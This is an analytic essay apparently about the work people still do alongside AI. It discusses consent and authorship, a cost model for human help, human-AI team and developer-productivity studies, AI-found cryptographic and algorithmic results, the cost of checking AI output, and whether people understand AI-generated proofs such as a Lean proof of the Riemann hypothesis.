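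One of Denning's examples is Cyc, a project started in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and they still weren't enough to make a program behave like an expert. Another is a virtuoso violinist, who can play beautifully but can't tell a beginner how to do it.

Cyc is good evidence that people can't give a computer common sense by writing it down, but modern AI doesn't learn that way. Denning argues that if people can't describe something, no computer can represent it. Face recognition is a counterexample. Nobody can explain how they recognise a friend's face, yet programs learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs. The skill is encoded in the program's numerical settings, although no person put it there or could read it off.

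Denning partly concedes the point. He expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own that people won't be able to understand. If so, computers can have some tacit knowledge, and he needs a reason why they can't have the human kind. His reason is that human tacit knowledge is embodied, and that nobody knows what to look for in the body to find it. That may be true today, but not knowing how to find the knowledge doesn't make it impossible to copy. A machine might also learn the same skill without copying anything from a human body.

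Denning's violinist example combines a claim about what a robot can feel with a claim about what it can do. He says that a robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels while playing. He could be right, but the robot could still learn to play well enough to move an audience.

A weaker version of Denning's argument is more convincing. Much of what people know has never been recorded, such as which customer needs careful handling or why a family avoids a certain subject at dinner, and a model can't use information it doesn't have. But a new employee doesn't have it either, and picks it up by being there. For now, looking after children in an unfamiliar home is a plausible candidate for a task that people find easy and AI fails, because it requires both unrecorded knowledge and a body. Denning's argument doesn't show that AI will keep failing at it.

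### Tasks that need a person

Before an operation, a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Even if a model could predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a patient would agree, the surgeon would still have to ask, because consent is something the patient does, and it changes what the surgeon is allowed to do. Likewise, a perfect forecast of how everyone will vote can't replace an election.

Reporting one's own preferences is a mixed case. If someone is choosing between two flats, a model might predict better than they can which one they will be happier in. But its prediction doesn't count as their choice unless they have agreed to let it choose. Sometimes the model may also have no preference to predict yet, because the person won't form one until they have thought about the options.

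One way to tell a problem from a role is to ask whether a better model would change anything. Tying a shoelace is a problem because a better robot could do it. No model, however good, could give a patient's consent, so it makes little sense to call that a failure of AI or to rank it by difficulty. Giving consent and stating one's own preferences are roles that people keep by definition, although they can delegate parts of them, as when someone gives a relative the power to make medical decisions.

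Other roles stay with people only because people have decided they should. Computers have played better chess than any human for many years, but the world championship is still for people. Bearing responsibility seems to be mostly this kind of role. When a model causes damage, people blame its developer or whoever used it, because those parties can pay compensation or face punishment. Companies already bear legal responsibility without being human, so a society could in principle extend similar responsibility to AI systems. That might be a bad idea, for instance because it would let developers avoid blame, but it is possible, unlike consenting for someone else without their permission.

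The current dispute is over authorship. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It holds human authors solely responsible for a result's correctness and citations, even when AI did much of the work. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

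The AI companies instead list themselves as authors. Hermes (2026), in *ETH Is Dead*, notes that the only author on OpenAI's October refutation is "OPENAI". Anthropic also put its own name on its version, which it labeled as primarily AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". A company can correct or withdraw a paper, as OpenAI did with several of its October proofs, but readers can't tell which person, if any, is prepared to defend the argument.

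The Declaration's rule works better for responsibility than for credit. Someone has to answer for mistakes, and it is reasonable to insist that this be a person. Credit is also a factual claim about who had the idea. If a model found the core of an algorithm with no human input, it would be misleading to name the person who started the run as its discoverer. The Declaration says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". That is a good reason to credit the mathematicians whose work the model learned from, but there may be thousands of them. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, adds that mathematicians don't normally cite everything their sources relied on. As AI-generated proofs build on one another, human credit may be diluted anyway, and profbachman finds no recommendation in the Declaration that would prevent this.

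Universities have a more immediate problem, because they use authorship to decide whom to hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, worries that once departments judge candidates by how much AI help they disclose, candidates will word their disclosures carefully or mislead. He recommends guidelines from a group of theoretical computer scientists, who want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them, for example by having the candidate explain the work at a blackboard.

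## When a person in the loop saves time or money

Most work, unlike a patient's consent, doesn't have to come from a person. An AI system might eventually finish it alone, but involving a person can save time or money. Someone who knows where to look, or who spots a mistake early, can prevent many failed attempts.

### What help is worth

Suppose an AI system keeps trying a problem until it succeeds. Each attempt costs *c*, and checking the result costs *v*. Every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Write *E* for the average total cost. The first attempt costs *c* + *v*. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the remaining cost is again *E* on average. So

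*E* = (*c* + *v*) + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = (*c* + *v*)/*p*.

While pass@*k* is the chance that *k* attempts will be enough, *E* is the average bill for carrying on until one works.

Now suppose a person can raise the chance of success from *p* to *r* with one piece of advice, such as naming the right method. The attempts then cost (*c* + *v*)/*r* on average, so the advice is worth buying at any price below

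(*c* + *v*)(1/*p* − 1/*r*).

Suppose an attempt and its check cost $400 together. At a 2% chance of success, the system needs 50 attempts on average, which cost $20,000. Advice that raises the chance to 10% reduces the average cost to $4,000, so it is worth up to $16,000. If the chance is already 50%, advice that raises it to 60% reduces the average cost from $800 to $667 and is worth only about $133. A specialist who charges $300 an hour would be a bargain in the first case, but in the second, even half an hour of their time would cost more than it saves.

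When the person has to help with every attempt, it is worth paying at most (*c* + *v*)(*r*/*p* − 1) per attempt, which is $1,600 in the first case and $80 in the second.

The value of the answer also limits what help is worth. If solving the problem is worth $5,000, nobody would spend $20,000 to solve it with AI alone. With the advice, the attempts cost $4,000, so the advice is worth at most $1,000.

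The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. GPT-5's repeated runs on FrontierMath showed that a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Suppose a system has a 20% chance per attempt on half of a company's problems and no chance on the other half. After ten failures on a problem, there is only about a 10% chance that it belongs to the solvable half. So it often makes sense to let AI try alone first and bring in a person after repeated failures. People then spend no time on the easy problems and can work on the ones AI is unlikely to solve.

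A person can also help in the middle of an attempt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question that had been open for 42 years. He wanted to prove whether a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but parts of them were correct, so Ryu checked each proof and put the correct parts into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

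In Epoch AI's example of a ten-step solution, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so it writes about 10,000 steps for each correct solution. If a person checks each step before the model continues, the model needs only about 20. But the person must be able to judge each step quickly, which usually takes an expert.

### Do pairs beat the better partner?

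The formula assumes that involving a person raises the chance of success, but in many experiments doing so has lowered it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper converted the 370 results into standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

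On average, pairs of a person and an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners alone. If only measured performance mattered, using just the stronger partner would have been better on average.

The average combines two opposite cases. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same set-up and the same AI accuracy, illustrate this.

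| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In the hotel task, each review is either fake or genuine, so overruling a correct answer always produces a wrong one. Overruling the AI therefore helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person does it. This AI was wrong in just 27% of cases overall, so people had to choose those cases well. The pairs scored four points below the AI, which means that for every 100 reviews, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

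The kind of task mattered too. Pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 results for creative tasks, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One explanation is that creative work is easy to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, both partners made the whole decision and the person had the last word.

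Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI that classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Human-AI pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few can have tested the models of late 2026.

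In the 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The analysis was itself divided between AI and people. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. That saved a huge amount of reading, but even if a sample of 30 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this sampling as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits.

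### Chess teams

Chess shows what can happen to a partnership as the AI improves. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers. A month later, they drew 3–3 in a match in which both could consult a computer. The computers made up for much of the difference between the two players.

In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov later credited their better process for deciding which positions the computers should examine more deeply. People were thus still useful partners to chess computers eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion.

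The advantage faded as chess programs got stronger. In 2017, a program playing without human help won a freestyle tournament. In correspondence chess, where players can also use programs and have days to think about each move, nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw.

The cost formula gives the same result for any system that rarely fails. If an AI system succeeds 99% of the time, even perfect help saves only about 1% of the cost of an attempt, or $4 in the earlier example. A person who sometimes overrules a good answer can easily cost more than that. Chess is an extreme case, though, because its rules and goal never change. In research or business, a person may still need to decide the goal.

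### Software developers

Software trials mostly test instead whether adding AI saves a person time. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. According to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

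The developers had expected AI to make their work take 24% less time. It took 19% more, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. People's impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether working with AI helps.

METR started a larger study with newer tools in August 2025. The table compares the two studies. Its figures for the later one are the estimates METR (2026) published in February.

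| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later estimates are compatible with no effect. But the real savings were probably larger, as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

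Some developers had begun to run several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. Suppose a developer runs three one-hour tasks side by side and finishes them all in 90 minutes. Timed separately, each task would appear to take 50% longer, even though the developer did three hours' work in half the time.

In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

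The effect of AI also varies a lot around these averages. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79% and found the data compatible with large effects in either direction. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that AI saved about 6% of the time overall in the later study, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. So developers may misjudge how much AI helps them overall and still have some idea of which tasks to give it.

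METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), gave all participants eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone gets an AI model, this design avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without one.

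The 1.8 figure measures what a better model adds to a person's work. To measure what the person adds, a trial must also include the AI working alone. This comparison matters more now that the best models can finish tasks that take people about a week. Without it, a company could pay for eight hours of a developer's time and never find out that the model would have done as well by itself.

### Who does what in research

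In the most autonomous recent research projects, people did little more than manage the project. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was then a candidate for a US standard. HAWK was supposed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the smallest version, this reduced the steps needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

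The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. They advised it on things like how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. The project took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs.

If the researcher had worked all 60 hours at $200 an hour, they would have cost $12,000. If we treat the project as a single $100,000 attempt, they would have needed to raise the chance of success only from 50% to 56% to cover that cost. Nobody ran the project without a researcher for comparison, so their real effect is unknown.

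In a second project, the human contribution was mostly persistence. Anthropic asked Claude for a better attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the first runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then set a harder target and insisted on new ideas, in a few short messages that contained no cryptography. Claude worked for days and found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If those messages made the difference, the help took very little of the researcher's time.

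The work on 3SUM had a different division of labour. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring the method's overheads, so the result matters only for theory.

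An internal Claude model had found the key algorithm while working on a different task, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic then shared it with the two researchers and offered to pay them. They replaced part of the argument with known results, removed the need for random choices and added the citations Claude had left out. They also extended the algorithm to a related problem in which the questions arrive one at a time. Once the paper was finished, another run of an Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean.

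Claude had already found the algorithm, so this work benefited everyone who would later read or use the result. If a clearer paper saves 200 specialists five hours each, the 1,000 hours saved would justify several months of two people's time.

Vassilevska Williams also tested how much a human hint would have helped. Years earlier, she and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same general approach, but it didn't work on the examples they chose. She gave Akmal's old notes and two published papers to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model solved the first part of the problem in under half an hour and the second in under an hour. The rest follows from known results. Without the notes, both models failed the first part in all three of their attempts.

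The formula gives the highest value to this kind of help, since the chance of success without it was apparently low. But each model had only one run with the notes, and Vassilevska Williams already knew the answer when choosing which papers to attach. The notes were also free only because someone had already done the work. A company that wanted such a hint on a new problem might have to pay for years of research, most of it unsuccessful.

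People and AI can also take turns. Quanta Magazine reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues gave a system based on Google's Gemini a simple case of a geometry problem. The system's proof was clear enough for them to see how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the system filled in the details. Spotting a generalisation like this is harder to plan for than a fixed division of tasks.

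### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Even if Claude had found it instantly, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of five.

The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, which would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so the researchers had to follow the reasoning instead. They weren't cryptographers, so they spent several hundred hours learning the field and checking the claim. An easy test like the one for HAWK keeps *v* small, but without one *v* can equal or exceed the cost of the AI's work.

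The bottleneck gets worse when AI produces results faster than people can check them. Suppose AI writes 50 proofs a week, 10% of them are correct, and a group of experts can check ten a week. On average, the experts will confirm one correct proof a week, and they will still confirm only one if AI writes 500 proofs a week of the same quality. A program that threw out 80% of the wrong proofs and none of the correct ones would help much more. It would reduce the original 50 to five correct proofs and nine wrong ones, so the experts would confirm between three and four a week on average.

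Fortnow counted 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release of 6 October, and nobody outside the company had had time to verify them fully. If each took a week to check, one specialist would need about 14 years to check them all. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results, which reduced that work considerably.

Human checkers also make mistakes, which the cost formula ignores. If two of 100 proofs are correct, a checker who accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones will accept two correct proofs and about five wrong ones, so most of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If ten of the 100 were correct, only about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. The formula therefore underestimates both the cost of a low success rate and the value of help that raises it.

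AI can make people who check its work more likely to make mistakes. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) reports Tao's warning that AI writes polished arguments that can hide a weak step. In the same talk in March, Tao said that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in math and theoretical physics. He expects the scarce skills to become choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. Lean does part of the checking, but many fields have no equivalent tool.

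A medical pilot in Utah limits the cost of checking an AI's decisions by reducing the checks in stages. Since 5 October, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm it can do.

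Checking a prescription is worth the money if the check costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Suppose a check costs $20 and catches 80% of mistakes, and a mistake does $1,000 of harm. Checking every prescription then saves money if the AI makes mistakes in more than 2.5% of them. A hundred prescriptions without a mistake would rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. With these invented figures, doctors could reasonably stop checking every prescription after somewhere between 100 and 500 in a row without a mistake.

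The calculation changes if a rare mistake can do serious harm. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 39% chance of happening at least once among the first 500. It would probably first happen after the doctors had moved to weekly samples, and they would see it only if that patient's prescription was in a sample.

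## When the aim is understanding

A patient with acne wants the prescription to work and has little reason to care whether anyone understands how the AI chose it. Mathematicians usually want to understand an answer as well as know that it's correct, so they need people for different things.

Someone can know from a reliable teacher that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². They can also have a short, checked proof, which shows that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)², so each step leads from one square to the next. Or they can understand why it's true by picturing a square of dots in which each new odd number adds an L-shaped layer along two sides of the previous square.

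The picture also lets them answer questions they haven't seen before. The sum 5 + 7 + 9 is a 5 × 5 square with a 2 × 2 square missing from one corner, so it must be 21.

In the past, whoever found a proof usually had to understand it well enough to write it down, so at least one person could explain it. In 2026, AI began to produce checked proofs that nobody could explain.

### The Riemann proof

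Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certification rests on four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release, as a test for any AI-generated Lean proof (Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them):

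1. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

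Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas without finding an error. This is stronger evidence than most published theorems have, since a journal typically relies on a few referees.

Being readable doesn't make a proof correct. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

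A Lean check may also fail to cover the written argument that people read. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but someone who studies the written version may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

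In his announcement, Alpöge said the written Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long. A few days later he apologised and said the figure was a joke he had expected mathematicians to recognise (自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026)). Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

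The Lean code was nearly as hard to follow. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it was seven times as long as Mathlib and that only one of its files contained comments. The final argument took up just 6.6% of the code, and most of the rest built tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code, but this removed only about 8%, and they never got the shortened version to compile.

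On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions. The compact edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. The reading times in the table assume ten seconds a line and a 40-hour week.

| Version | Lines of code | Files | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | about 175,000 | 23 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 801 | 5 months |
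| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 792 | 5 weeks |

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. If the original is taken to be 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because a line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

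People can already describe the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. Show that certain weighted sums over the primes never exceed their expected value by much more than √*x*, throughout long stretches of numbers that start as far out as one likes.
2. Show that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line, where the hypothesis places the zeros, would push the sums above that limit. No such zero can therefore exist.
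3. Use a known symmetry. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero to the left of the line would have a partner on the right, which step 2 rules out.

Specialists understand the last two steps well, but the first is difficult and draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and its second version came out two days after the proof. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further assumptions without proving any of them outright. So it doesn't yet explain why the hardest part is true.

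In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". Aaronson thinks this will probably take years.

### How much Alpöge contributed

Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's method with the one OpenAI used in October. Alpöge, an expert, spent months guiding Claude, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the starting ideas, but Claude made some of the decisive choices. Mowshowitz quotes an example Alpöge gives from the estimate of a sum over primes up to *X*. The method chains together many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which is a million copies when *X* is one trillion.

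Alpöge has also said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and that he described those parts by paraphrasing a summary from Claude. He plans to study the argument and write it up properly. So even the person who guided the work had a checked proof before he fully understood it.

### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs one of *k* colours and each line has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Khot conjectured that when some colouring obeys 99% of the rules and *k* is large enough, finding one that obeys even 1% is as hard as the NP-complete problems. This matters because it implies that for many practical problems, no fast method gives better approximate answers than one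 researchers already use, unless P equals NP.

This proof came with a Lean certificate and a paper. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, tried to read the paper on the evening of its release. She had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, but she found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply when known results seemed to rule that out. Many of the citations were irrelevant or confusing.

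She then asked GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to guarantee. Astra put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

One expert's first evening of reading can't show how hard the proof will be to understand in the long run. Moshkovitz also had two different kinds of complaint. An editor could fix the missing explanations and poor citations. But she also found the main construction, a new recursive code, bizarre, and suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. Better writing wouldn't make the code more natural, though people sometimes get used to strange ideas.

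Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, treats OpenAI's October papers as a familiar failure. Anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and at the very least to say which steps are new and which are well known. A journal would send back a paper that didn't do this. On this view, a company that releases a proof should make it readable itself rather than leave that work to everyone else.

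### Proofs that people did digest

By 19 October, 13 days after OpenAI released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, experts understood how it worked. Quanta Magazine names two of these experts, Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whose techniques the proof partly used. The proof's ideas were already familiar, so readers mainly had to learn how they fitted together.

Radziwiłł says that "the vast majority of consequences" of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. If so, the November proof added relatively few consequences, and more of its value must lie in its methods, which other mathematicians can't use until they understand them.

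The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, is another example. It concerns polynomials that take *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and give a value between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much that value changes, on average, when the bit flips. The conjecture is that if a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies substantially from one input to another, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*, however many bits there are.

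The condition about variation is necessary. The average of 10,000 bits is a degree-1 polynomial in which no bit has much influence. But for random bits its value hardly varies, and is nearly always within 0.015 of one half.

The conjecture matters for quantum computing because of an argument that Aaronson and Ambainis had already worked out:

1. If a quantum algorithm reads its data *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*.
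2. A classical computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on.
3. It stops when the polynomial barely varies any more, since it then knows the algorithm's likely answer.
4. If the conjecture is true, this takes only about a fixed power of *T* readings on most inputs.

A quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than a classical computer needs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the new proof gives an influence of at least roughly 1/*d*⁶. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work at the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an internal Claude model.

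By the time Aaronson wrote about the proof on 8 November, experts had read and understood it. Guy Blanc of MIT, with Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan of Stanford, had written a clear explanation of it. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks but had to keep it secret until the announcement. If the experts also saw it early, they had time to digest it before it became public, unlike Moshkovitz with the Unique Games paper.

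Aaronson, one of the people who posed the problem, hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because experts he trusted had understood it. A field can therefore understand a proof even when most of its members don't.

In other cases, a proof's own authors worked to make it understandable. On 8 September, Tao (2026) described an AI-assisted result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on the equations of fluid flow. The pair had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form, and Buckmaster explained some of the main ideas to Tao by phone. Tao could then summarise the strategy in a few sentences. Alpöge and Buckmaster repeatedly add small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each set of ripples until it dominates, just in time for the next set.

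Alpöge and Buckmaster announced further results on these equations on the same day as the Riemann proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's three results from most to least "digested": a readable proof about the Euler equations, then one about Navier–Stokes, and last the Riemann proof.

These cases suggest that a proof is easier to digest if it uses familiar ideas, if specialists are ready to read it, and if someone writes an explanation before the proof is released. But there are too few cases to tell which of these matters most. The Riemann proof may also be too broad for any one specialist to read. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

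### Can anyone understand on your behalf?

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a quotation from the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If Thurston was right, a proof that nobody understands still leaves work to do.

In the 1970s, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field, even though plenty of interesting questions remained. He later attributed their leaving partly to how hard his papers were for outsiders to learn from. One person can therefore cause the same problem as AI by producing proofs faster than explanations, but not in hundreds of fields at once.

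Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, distinguishes "official math" from "secret math". Official math is the formal system of axioms and proofs. Secret math is the intuition people use to decide what to define and what ought to be true. One of his examples is a theorem from an old preprint, whose proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding the language to express it. He later used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. That result made his reputation, but he considers the definitions the better work.

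Universities don't reward that kind of work much. Bessis jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no points and explanations lose them. He quotes G. H. Hardy's view that exposition is "work for second-rate minds". Rewarding people for proving hard theorems made some sense when doing so usually required deep understanding, but it makes less sense when a model can prove one without improving anyone's understanding.

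Bessis also describes a theorem he announced on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up. He says that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. An AI company can remove that incentive for a whole field by posting a correct but unreadable proof.

Tao (2026) made this argument about the Navier–Stokes problem on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so Tao expected a solution to make little difference to weather forecasts, for example. He thought the problem was valuable mainly because work on it might lead to further advances, and that a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" it as a source of them. In their declaration of 11 September, the Fields medallists made the general point that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

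Tao has also proposed labelling problems "analysis-required" when an answer alone isn't enough. A company could still post a proof without explaining it. The label would mainly affect who gets credit, if journals and prize committees agreed not to treat the problem as settled until someone had explained the solution. They would also have to agree on what counts as an explanation.

If the aim is for people to understand something, they have to do the understanding themselves, just as nobody can get fit by paying someone else to exercise. Understanding is similar to a patient's consent in this way, because a better model wouldn't remove the need for a person. This argument shows that mathematics needs people who learn, but it leaves open whether mathematics needs people who discover theorems or write explanations, and how many people have to understand a result.

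### What AI could take over

AI can already do part of the explaining. Astra helped Moshkovitz work through the Unique Games paper, and Rubinstein used three AI systems to write the guide to the Riemann proof. A patient AI tutor that answers any question might teach better than a busy professor.

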